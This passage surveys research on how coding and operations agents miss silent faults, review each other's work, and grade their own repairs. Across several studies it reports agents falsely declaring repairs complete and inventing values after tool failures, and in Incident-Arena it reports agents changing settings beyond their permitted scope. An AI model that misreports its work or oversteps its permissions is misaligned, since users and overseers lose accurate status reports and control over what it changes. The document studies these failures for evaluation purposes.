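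The hidden tests were sometimes at fault too. One model classified the causes of 4,787 failed requests, including both new features that failed and old ones that broke. A second model reran the 1,733 unclear cases and attributed 795 of them to tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. Excluding those 795 would lower the overall failure rate from 8.6% to about 7.2%. However, another model or another attempt had passed nearly all of the 1,733 unclear cases. The labels are also uncertain, since two models assigned the same cause only 55% of the time in an earlier comparison.

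### How one missed mistake affects later work

On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, meaning their code passed every hidden test after request 20. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39%. In just under 40% of attempts, every request passed when the agent submitted it and nothing broke along the way.

A low failure rate per request is enough to produce this result. If each request in a chain that is still free of failures fails with probability *h*, the chance of getting through all 20 without a failure is

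(1 − *h*)^20.

For Opus 5.5, *h* was about 2.8%, which gives 57%, compared with 56% measured on its first attempts. For Opus 4.8, *h* was about 6%, which gives 29%, compared with 27.5% measured. Of the 12,401 hidden tests that failed at some point in these runs, only 27% ever passed again.

The paper's success rates for single requests come from different setups. Within the chains, agents passed 66% to 84% of requests, but a request counted as failed if a test from an earlier request was still failing. When the ten models instead started from the developers' own code, they passed 93% to 97%. The abstract compares the 51% for chains with 95% for requests "taken one at a time". It doesn't say which setup produced the 95%, but the figure matches the runs on developers' code.

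Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether agents write code that is hard to build on. In one experiment, the model retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests, then attempted the next one. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged only one percentage point lower than on the developers' code, which suggests that verified agent code is nearly as good a base as human code.

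Coding agents fail more often when they build on a missed mistake than on verified work. For five models, the researchers continued a chain of requests after a missed mistake, within the same conversation, and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The next request failed 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a verified success.

Part of this gap arises because hard requests tend to follow other hard requests. To separate the two effects, three of the models attempted the same next requests from the developers' code:

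| Model | Failure rate after an undetected mistake | Failure rate on the same requests, from developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 6% |

The differences for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are too large to be due to chance, but the difference for Fable 5 might be. So for at least two of the three models, an undetected mistake makes the next request more likely to fail.

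### Asking another agent to review the work

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent could find what the first one missed. The reviewing agents were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The test used 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model reviewed all 2,180 items without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run its own tests.

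Seven of the reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, rejected more of the wrong implementations but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong implementations and about 42% of the correct ones, so its verdict was almost no help in telling them apart.

The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, rejected about 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. If it reviewed ordinary submissions, of which 8.6% are wrong, Bayes' rule implies that only about 22% of those it rejected would be wrong.

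Although they were not told which implementations were their own, the three strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. A model would produce this pattern if it misread a request the same way when writing the code and when reviewing it, much as programmers working separately made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

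The test was hard for reviewers because each wrong implementation was one its author had already submitted as complete. Reviewers would probably do better on unfinished code with obvious errors, but a user would want them to review an agent's finished work.

Tests that a model writes from the request alone are not a reliable check of whether code is correct. When four models wrote such tests, between 30% and 56% of each model's test suites passed the developers' correct code. For most of the models, more than half of the suites rejected it.

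### What one message from outside changes

The researchers also measured how much an agent improves when something outside it reports a failure. After a failed request, they told the agent only that external verification had failed and that it should fix the code. They ran this in two setups. In the benchmark's standard setup, each request and each repair starts a new conversation. In the other, the whole chain is a single conversation, so the agent still has a record of how it wrote the code.

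| Message | Setup | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once after a missed mistake | One conversation | 5 | The agent repaired 29% to 45% of the failed requests |
| The same, after every failed request | One conversation; every request must pass, if necessary after one repair | 5 | Chain completion rose from 28–66% to 41–78% |
| The same, after every failed request except the last | New conversations; only the final code must pass | 10 | Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59% |
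| The same, once after a failed request | New conversations | Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | The agent repaired 17% and 13% |
| Names of the failing tests, once | New conversations | Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | The agent repaired 45% and 37% |

The improvement came from the message, since restarting on the same broken code in a new conversation without it did not help. In the single-conversation setup, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Some of that difference may be because the mistakes that agents repaired were in easier parts of the project.

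Users help a coding agent more by reporting what went wrong than by repeating that something did. In new conversations, Opus 5.5 repaired 29% of its failed requests after four rounds of a message saying only that something was wrong, compared with 45% after one round when it was told which tests had failed.

Repairs also broke working code. In the standard setup, the agent had to repair code without any memory of writing it, and the share of chains in which something that had worked later broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. When the message named the failing tests, the agent made larger changes, and 12% to 13% of repair rounds broke a previously passing test, compared with 5% to 7% with the bare message.

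Since real monitors and users are sometimes wrong, Cuadron and Gupta also tested false alarms. On 100 chains in the single-conversation setup, they rejected some correct submissions at random:

| Outside check | GPT-5.6: chains completed | GPT-6 Astra: chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Always right | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects 10% of correct work | 58% | 64% |
| Rejects 50% of correct work | 47% | 53% |

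The agents nearly always altered correct code in response to a message that it was wrong, resubmitting it unchanged in only about 1% of cases. About 98% of these unnecessary repairs left the code still passing.

False alarms did more harm when each repair began in a new conversation. Between 4% and 11% of the unnecessary repairs broke something. With false alarms on 10% of its correct work, GPT-5.6 completed 41% of the chains, compared with 49% without an outside check, though with only 100 chains the gap could be chance. The four other models with complete results at that false-alarm rate scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher with the check than without it.

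## Do agents notice faults that raise no error?

A coding agent's checks depend on tools such as databases and APIs. If a tool returns a wrong result, even a well-chosen check can mislead the agent. A loud fault, such as a timeout, returns an error. A quiet fault causes a silent failure, in which the result looks normal but is wrong, stale or incomplete. In the 20-copy example, the broken copy has a loud fault if it returns an error message and a quiet one if it returns last month's prices.

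Researchers test how agents respond to faults by making a working tool fail on purpose. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Tools Fail*. They gave five language models arithmetic problems together with a calculator's answer, in which they had changed a digit, the size or the sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped considerably, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy, for example, from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. When GPT-4's only task was to accept or reject the calculator's answer, it was right more than 90% of the time.

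These models are long out of date, and checking one sum is easier than spotting an odd number partway through a long job.

### Wrong values in the middle of a task

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services, such as travel booking and stock trading. In each faulty trial, a single timeout, missing tool, renamed parameter or corrupted value occurred once. The first three return an error, but a corrupted value is a result of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number that is off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A separate language model read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told which trials had a fault.

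Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and excluded 226 in which the planned fault never occurred.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The three loud faults had nearly identical rates, although they call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result.

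The 58.8% detection rate overstates how well agents can tell wrong results from correct ones, because they also objected to more than a quarter of the correct results. Suppose one result in ten is wrong without raising an error. By Bayes' rule, an objection from the agent would raise the probability that a result is wrong from 10% to about 20%, and no objection would lower it to about 6%.

Corrupted values had little effect on what the agents did to the simulated services. A run with a corrupted value left a service in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. But a wrong value that the agent only reads can still end up in its report to the user.

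The six models formed three pairs, each made up of an ordinary model and a reasoning variant that works through a problem before answering. The reasoning variants noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered no more often. In one pair, Kraishan also told the agents to check every result against what they expected, but this didn't help. They noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it.

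The evidence against reasoning models is weak. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Qwen3, all from 2025 or earlier, and Haiku is the smallest kind of Claude model. The reasoning variants could think only briefly. R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran. The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning variants was clearest in the Qwen pair.

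Newer and larger models still have trouble with quiet faults. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, on e-commerce tasks. Each agent took over a task partway through, with a record of the earlier tool calls. The researchers prepared three versions of each record, which differed in one result:

| Result in the record | Tasks completed, range across models |
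|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% |
| Error | 51–56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 28–40% |

The agents could have recovered in every case, because calling the tool again returned the right value. They did worst when the tool had put something in the wrong category. For example, a tool might label a user as interested in "blockchain" because a football video the user watched mentioned it. The label looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what else the user watches.

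### How much the response gives away

Some quiet faults can be seen by reading the tool's response carefully. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance and made it call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted how often the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for not having one. This never happened under their standard prompt when the response had the status "error", but it happened in about 19% of cases when the status was "ok". The rate was 45% if the value read "[REDACTED]", 23% if it was garbled and 4% if the response broke off before the value.

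Sethi and colleagues eliminated nearly all of these false answers by requiring the model to first write a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Across all faults, loud and quiet, the rate of false answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. Because the tool failed in every trial, the experiment does not show whether the extra line would also make the model reject good data.

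Agents find incomplete data harder to recognize than denied access. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents real files, databases and a command line, and injected nine kinds of fault. In one task, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. With truncated data, 38% of runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When the system denied access to a file, 15% of runs ended that way, and in 78% the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no answer.

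Kaynar and colleagues found that agents usually accepted bad data when they first received it, rather than making up answers after several failed attempts to get the data. In 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the call no more than once. Among runs with a persistent, visible error, agents that retried at least three times gave a made-up answer 7% of the time, compared with 21% for those that retried once or not at all.

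The researchers then had a second, stronger model monitor the agents. The monitor included ordinary code that checked whether the numbers in an answer appeared in a tool's output or followed from the rows retrieved. If the numbers failed this check, the monitor prompted the agent to revise its answer. Made-up answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of all runs with a planned fault, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

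With truncated data, made-up answers fell only from 38% to 32%. The monitor acted only after an error appeared, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. Even when it did act, a total calculated from half the rows agreed with the rows the agent had received, and neither the monitor nor the agent could see the missing ones.

Reasoning helped in this study. When the researchers stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, made-up answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This seems to contradict Kraishan, but Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, while Kraishan's judge looked at the agent's next message. If a reasoning model spotted a problem in its private reasoning and changed its actions without saying why, the judge would count it as not noticing. That might explain why Kraishan's reasoning variants changed their actions more often, but not why they recovered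 no more often.

### What counts as noticing

The studies use different definitions, so their percentages are not comparable:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Loud faults | Quiet faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | The agent's next message treats the result as a problem | 91% | 59% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent identifies the anomaly and takes a related action | 47–59% | 21–34% |
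| Sethi and colleagues | The response states an unsupported value or gives a false reason for having none | 0% | 4–45% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The final answer states a wrong or unsupported value as fact | 6–15% | 16–38% |

The second row gives ranges across models, and the last two rows give ranges across kinds of fault. High numbers are good in the first two rows and bad in the last two. If an agent wrote "this number looks odd" and then used the number, Kraishan would count the fault as noticed, but Zhang and colleagues would not. The lower rates in the second row therefore do not show that newer models notice fewer faults.

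In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that noticed a wrong value and called the tool again still failed the task about a third of the time. Some got the right value and then replaced it with their own guess.

All four studies and two other benchmarks found that agents handle loud faults better than quiet ones. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), recovery rates were 37% lower after quiet faults than after loud ones. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents reused the value from a quiet fault in 42% of their follow-up steps, but they never passed on an error message as if it were data.

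The studies also suggest that an instruction to be careful works only when the agent has evidence of the fault. It helped with the broken calculator, where the model could do the sum itself, and with redacted or garbled values, which the model could see. But when data was truncated and the agents had no such evidence, telling them never to make up a value left the rate of made-up answers at about 40%.

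None of these experiments tested agents on modifying software. The one by Kaynar and colleagues comes closest, because its agents used files, databases and a command line.

### Quiet faults in public APIs

Injected faults do not show how common quiet faults are in practice. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible mistakes to 15 public APIs that researchers use to look up genes, chemicals, species and publications. Eleven of them responded to at least one mistake with HTTP status 200, which means success, and a misleading result:

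| Mistake in the request | What the API did | APIs affected |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly wrong name for a filter | Ignored the filter and counted all the records | 10 of 15 |
| More records per page than the API allows | Returned fewer records, with no error | 6 of 14 |
| A typo in a filter's value | Ignored the filter | 3 of 14 |

The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

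It is debatable whether these APIs were faulty, since the requests were wrong. But five of the 15 rejected a misnamed filter with an error, which would have alerted the caller. The other ten returned a wrong answer that a monitor counting errors would record as a success.

Information can also disappear between the API and the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific databases and tools on ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to such resources. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Fifty-two of the failures arose in an API and 25 in a wrapper, the small program that connects the agent to the API. One wrapper, for a database of genetic variants, dropped the field that shows which submissions count toward a variant's overall classification. The agent generally told the user about loud failures but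 often did not mention silent ones.

The 91 cases do not measure how common such failures are, because the researchers tested only problems they already suspected. They also defined these failures broadly, counting features that a website offers but its API lacks.

### How SilentGuard finds a wrong count

If an API ignores a filter and returns a plausible number, nothing in the response shows the mistake. Dip and colleagues therefore built SilentGuard, which runs in the harness, the code that carries out an agent's tool calls. It sends the API extra queries and tests the results against invariants, properties that any correct API must have.

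The main invariant concerns counts. If *N* is the number of records that match a filter, then for any two conditions A and B

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A).

Suppose a catalog contains 90 tumor samples, of which 60 passed a quality test and 30 did not. A correct API returns 60 for the samples that passed, 30 for those that did not, and 90 with no filter, so the two filtered counts add up to the total. An API that ignores the quality filter returns 90 each time, so the filtered counts add up to 180 instead of 90. SilentGuard repeats this test for each condition in the query. A correct API can also fail the test, since a sample with no quality result might match neither filter.

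SilentGuard has several other checks:

- It changes a filter's value and repeats the query. If the count stays the same, the API is probably ignoring the filter. This caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the APIs had ignored.
- If the answer is a list, it checks that every record matches the filter.
- If the API publishes a list of its parameters, it rejects any request that uses a name not on the list.
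- Where no exact rule exists, it uses rules learned from good responses, for example that a price is always positive.

Learned rules can be wrong, so SilentGuard estimates how often each would raise a false alarm. If a rule held in all *n* good responses examined, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). SilentGuard withholds a result only if that estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 good responses. No learned rule in the experiments was based on more than 52, so these rules produced only warnings.

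Learned rules also miss many faults. SilentGuard takes its learned rules from *Outcome Monitors* (2026), where such rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. In Dip and colleagues' counting tasks, the rules flagged 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one.

When a result fails a check, SilentGuard repeats the call once. If the new result also fails an exact check, SilentGuard removes the number before the agent sees it. It then accepts only a final count that has passed a check. After rejecting two final counts, SilentGuard itself answers "cannot be determined".

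### Why a warning was not enough

Dip and colleagues tested seven models with downloadable weights on counting tasks. The faults persisted, so asking again returned the same wrong number.

| What the agent received | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| A warning that the count failed the check | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| The warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
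| No number, because SilentGuard withheld it | 1.7% | 0–4% |

The agents had registered the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. By Kraishan's definition, many of them would count as having noticed the fault. But the task required a number, and the failed count was the only one they had.

Permission to say "cannot be determined" gave the agents another acceptable answer, but it did not help without the warning. With a general caution about unreliable tools that included the same permission, 73.3% of answers were wrong, because the agents had no particular reason to doubt the count. Sethi and colleagues' status line probably works because it also gives the model an accepted way to report failure, and in their experiment the response already contained the evidence of failure.

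The warning and permission helped some newer models more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89% of faulty runs without help, 11% with the warning, and 2% with both, so the warning alone was nearly enough for it. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were still wrong in 36% and 45% of faulty runs with both. When the researchers told the three models to run the check themselves, 4.5% of their answers were wrong, but their rate of correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

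### The cost in withheld answers

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by declining to answer. On tasks with a fault, it responded "cannot be determined" 95.8% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% without SilentGuard to 2.4% with it. An unguarded agent is sometimes right because some faults leave a count unchanged. On fault-free tasks, accuracy was 84.9% both with and without SilentGuard.

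Whether this is a good trade depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of tasks have one, the results for 100 tasks would be roughly:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SilentGuard | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| With SilentGuard | 64 | 2 | 33 |

At that rate, SilentGuard prevents 20 wrong answers and loses about four correct ones. The user gets no number in a third of the tasks.

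An agent can do better if it learns how to correct its request. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 90% to 21% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 70%. Nearly all of the improvement came from its check on parameter names. With that check, the agent got an error where there had been none, in many cases with a list of the valid names, and could fix the request.

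The researchers also had the harness repair a failed count by calculating it another way. This produced many more correct answers on the faults they had designed it for. But on 216 tasks with new kinds of fault, the harness returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified.

SilentGuard did worse on those new faults, reducing wrong answers from 61% to 25%. The faults it missed did not violate the count invariant. For example, an API that matches the beginning of a word instead of the whole word makes the same mistake in every query, so its counts still add up. Dip and colleagues also built an API that gave false but consistent counts, and the full set of count checks caught only 2.8% of them. The agent would need a source of information other than the API to detect such a fault.

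## How well do agents judge the health of live systems?

A live service can recover slowly after a repair, or fail again a minute after an agent has tested it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) therefore graded agents' repairs by how the service behaved after the agent had finished.

### How Incident-Arena grades a repair

In each of the benchmark's 20 tasks, an agent must repair an application running under Kubernetes while simulated customers send it requests. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat service modeled on Slack, six use business software and one uses an online shop. The researchers plant one or more faults in the application, such as a database connection pool that is too small. The agent gets a minimal description of the problem, read-only access to logs and measurements, limited power to change the system, and one hour.

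When the agent declares the repair complete or runs out of time, the researchers stop it and grade the service in two ways:

- **Outcome.** For three minutes, fresh requests must succeed about as often and as fast as they do on a healthy copy of the application.
- **Safety.** The repair must survive a restart of the affected service or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. Protected data must be intact, and the agent must not have changed anything outside its permitted scope.

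A trial passes only if it meets both conditions. For each task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted reference repair passes and doing nothing fails.

Ten models attempted every task three times at each of their reasoning settings, for a total of 3,000 trials. Between 35% and 38% of the trials passed, a range that reflects slight differences between the paper's own counts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate at 59%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54%, and the lowest rate was 26%.

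Agents usually found part of the repair quickly, with a median time of 3.3 minutes to the first action in the reference repair. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with a usable record, the agent took every action in the reference repair, but 672 of those 1,638 trials (41%) still failed.

### What went wrong after the right actions

Fu and colleagues sorted all the failed trials by cause. A trial can appear in more than one row:

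| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed something it was not permitted to change | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps without declaring success | 317 |

Of the 672 trials that failed despite a complete set of reference actions, 340 failed only on outcome. The researchers say the agents in these trials did not know when to stop. In some trials the service was still recovering, for example because a queue was still draining. More often, the agent had not cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. Most of these services did not recover during the three minutes of grading, and waiting longer would not have been enough. The agent did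 not know the exact limits, but it should have been able to tell from the measurements it could read that something was still wrong.

Another 329 trials failed a safety check. The paper describes these as agents undoing their own success, which fits the 38 trials in which an agent fixed a connection pool and then raised it past its permitted maximum. The description fits less well for the largest group, 145 trials in which the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. The records show that an agent took the right kind of action but not that it chose a safe value, so many of these look like wrong repairs rather than undone ones. The split is also uncertain, because the paper does not account for the other three trials and one of its tables appears to show only 246 trials of any kind that failed on outcome alone.

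A repair may fail to last because the agent changed the running program but not the stored configuration. In the 20-copy example, an agent could correct the last copy by hand, but when Kubernetes replaced that copy, the new one might start with the old configuration. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when 18 combinations of agent and model attempted 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents' work passed 91.5% of the checks that the system functioned, 80.9% of the checks that the repair would last, and 38.9% of the checks that the agent had cleaned up. The decline partly reflects differences between tasks, because each kind of check covered a different mix of them.

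Agents also stopped after repairing only part of the problem. Twelve Incident-Arena tasks had more than one fault. In 595 trials of these tasks, the agent applied part of the reference repair. Only 15 of those trials passed, but the agent declared the repair complete in 549. Nearly all of these declarations were false successes, meaning claims that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not.

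### Why more checking went with less success

Agents that kept working after the last reference action did worse than those that stopped:

| What the agent did after the last reference action | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Made no further change | 638 | 70% |
| Made a further change | 931 | 53% |
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| Declared success after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
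| Declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |
| Ran fewer than 5 read-only checks | 518 | 63% |
| Ran 5 to 8 read-only checks | 444 | 66% |
| Ran 9 or more read-only checks | 607 | 52% |

An agent has more reason to keep checking when it sees that the service is still failing, so these numbers are not evidence that agents should check less. Suppose agents apply the same repair in 100 trials. In 70, the service recovers immediately, and the agent runs a brief check, stops and passes. In the other 30, the service is still failing, so the agent keeps working and fixes it in 10. The agents that stop early pass 100% of the time and those that keep working pass only 33%, even though the extra work turned ten failures into passes.

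Fu and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that hard tasks take longer and also fail more often. They compared trials of the same task and found that agents that declared success within two minutes did better than those that took at least five. The faster agents did better on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough trials in both groups, and the average gap was 20 percentage points. But the comparison does not account for other differences between trials of the same task, such as whether the first repair worked. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to assign some agents at random to check more.

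The number of checks an agent runs is also a poor measure of how thoroughly it checked. Nine commands that list pods and read settings count as nine checks, but none tests what a customer receives. The paper recommends verifying the service under load and then leaving the repair alone. This advice is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by instructing agents to follow it.

The evidence on reasoning is stronger in one respect, because the researchers chose each model's reasoning setting. Across the eight models with the same five settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −4.8 to +13.8 points, so the true effect could be a moderate improvement or none. The pass rate rose by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults and fell by 3.1 on tasks with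 one.

### One write that worked

The researchers built a variant of one task that no agent could solve. A program outside the agent's reach put the database fault back about once per second. At the end, the agent had to state whether the fault was resolved.

One agent configuration attempted the task 17 times. It wrongly reported the fault resolved in 11 runs and reported it unresolved in the other six. Each time it was wrong, the agent had repaired the database, sent a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned, and taken that as proof that the fault was resolved. On the normal version of the task, the same configuration repaired the fault and correctly reported the repair in all 17 runs.

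The agent seems to have reported in good faith, since its last test had passed. But that test was a write sent immediately after the repair, when it was most likely to succeed. A second write a few seconds later would probably have failed. Similarly, the Azure Front Door servers reported success before the cleanup step that crashed them.

Fu and colleagues present this test as evidence that their grading rejects false reports, which it did in all 11 cases. The test is limited evidence about agents because it used one configuration and an artificial fault. But real faults also come and go. The nearly full Azure storage server described earlier crashed and restarted repeatedly, and a test between crashes might have passed.

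### Agents that settle on the first explanation

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems. The agents had to explain each failure and then fix it. Four pairs of agent and model, using models from early 2026, fixed 40% to 79% of the problems. These scores are higher than those of the newer agents in Incident-Arena, but they do not show that the SREGym agents were better, because the tasks were different and the grading was probably easier. SREGym checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, but the paper does not describe a waiting period or restart before that check.

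SREGym found that agents tended to go wrong by treating the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, a shop's web front end lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Two of the agents, Stratus and Claude Code, did not inspect the front end in any run. Stratus blamed a low memory limit on another component, and Claude Code blamed the system that records request traces. When the researchers added unrelated, short-lived disturbances, such as a pod that crashed and recovered, every pair diagnosed fewer problems correctly.

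Some agents had the right evidence and still chose the wrong explanation. In one problem, a component crashed because its database had an invalid password. A health check that only opened a network connection to the database passed, but the program failed to log in. This suggests an authentication problem, but agents often blamed a shortage of memory. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still blamed memory.

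Agents fixed 68% to 89% of the problems they had diagnosed correctly, and 22% to 62% of those they had not. Restarting a service can clear a fault even when the agent has misunderstood its cause, but the fault may come back if the cause is still there. A healthy service after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the explanation in the agent's work report is right.

Persistence seems to have helped in some of these cases. Stratus can undo a failed repair and try another. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, and it fixed 62% of the problems it had misdiagnosed. With Kimi K2.5, it made an average of 1.9 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and fixed 22% of those problems. The models differ in other ways too, but the results are consistent with the idea that it helps to notice a persistent failure and try again, even if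 agents that spend longer on a problem fail more often overall.

Every problem in both benchmarks contains a fault, so neither measures how often an agent would report a fault in a healthy system. In the 1,079 tasks of *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, agents must explain reports of trouble in an online shop made up of 19 small services. No fault was planted in 195 of the tasks, but the published summary gives no separate result for them. Across the models tested, the best found every root cause in only 25.3% of incidents at medium difficulty, and the weakest proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of its investigations. An agent that invents causes for real incidents might also invent them for a healthy system, but that would have to be measured separately.

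### 22 incidents that the tests missed

In a benchmark, the agent is prompted to investigate, but the personal-assistant system that Wu studied had no such prompt. Its roughly 40 scheduled jobs collect material, summarize it with language models and send the results to one user over WhatsApp and Discord. The failures in the 22 incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

Wu grouped the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

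| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The real environment behaves differently from the test environment | 1 | A text-handling tool on macOS stopped at an invalid character, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| A program discards an error or removes its cause | 5 | An alert read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" when the real problem was an exhausted free quota |
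| The system turns an error into false content | 4 | An error page became a news analysis |
| Someone skips an operational step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the fault | 8 | A new job was built, tested and registered, but nobody scheduled it |

Wu calls the fourth kind of output "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable and false content. The reader sees no sign of the error, even if it was obvious inside the system. A simple script can also fail this way, without a language model. When one weekly review failed, a script sent leftover headings as findings and recorded that the model had done its work.

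A person found about 70% of the failures by reading the output, but this figure is rough, and Wu notes that the operator may have been unusually attentive. The sample excludes failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. Wu, the system's operator, classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also helped build the system and drafted the paper. No independent reviewer repeated the classification.

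These limits matter most for the percentages. The individual cases are more useful, because each has a documented chain of causes.

### How three of the failures stayed hidden

The error page came from a nightly job that looked for common themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character in one note cut short a request to the language model, and the server returned an error. The job logged the error message to the same output channel as its results, so the next program saved it as a finding. A second request then asked the model to find themes in the saved findings. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was a small change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

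The second case lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk kept failing because macOS denied the scheduled jobs access to it. Six explanations turned out to be wrong. The search took so long partly because the diagnostic tools were running under the same restriction. When macOS blocked them, they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. The tools now record a denial as a separate result. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent monitoring equipment should not count as healthy if it is still running but can no longer collect evidence.

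A coding agent can make the same mistake when it searches a log for errors. If it lacks permission to read the file and its command hides error messages, the search returns no lines, just as it would if the log contained no errors.

In the third case, 67 of the system's health checks passed for months without testing anything. The program that ran the checks read each one's code from a particular field in a configuration file, but these 67 stored their code under a different field name. The program ran empty code for them instead, which raised no error and so counted as a pass.

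### Proving that a check can fail

Wu discovered the empty checks through sabotage validation, in which an engineer adds a check, deliberately introduces the fault it should detect, confirms that the check fails, and then removes the fault. One new check still passed after the sabotage, and the investigation uncovered the other empty ones. The same method exposed checks that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and found only their own copy of it.

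An empty check passes whether or not the system works, so by Bayes' rule a pass leaves the odds that the system works unchanged, however many such checks there are. Deliberately breaking the system and seeing the check fail shows that the check can distinguish at least one broken system from a working one. Incident-Arena applied the same idea to its grading by confirming that every task fails if the agent does nothing.

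In the 20-copy example, an agent might write a script that compares the configuration of all the copies. To validate the script, the agent could run it on a test version of the service in which one copy has the old configuration. If the script still reports a match, it may be reading the central configuration file 20 times instead of the configuration each copy has loaded.

Sabotage shows only that the check detects the planted fault, and Bertolino and Strigini's doubts about artificial faults apply here too. Breaking a live service would also harm customers, so engineers usually need a test environment, which may differ from the real one.

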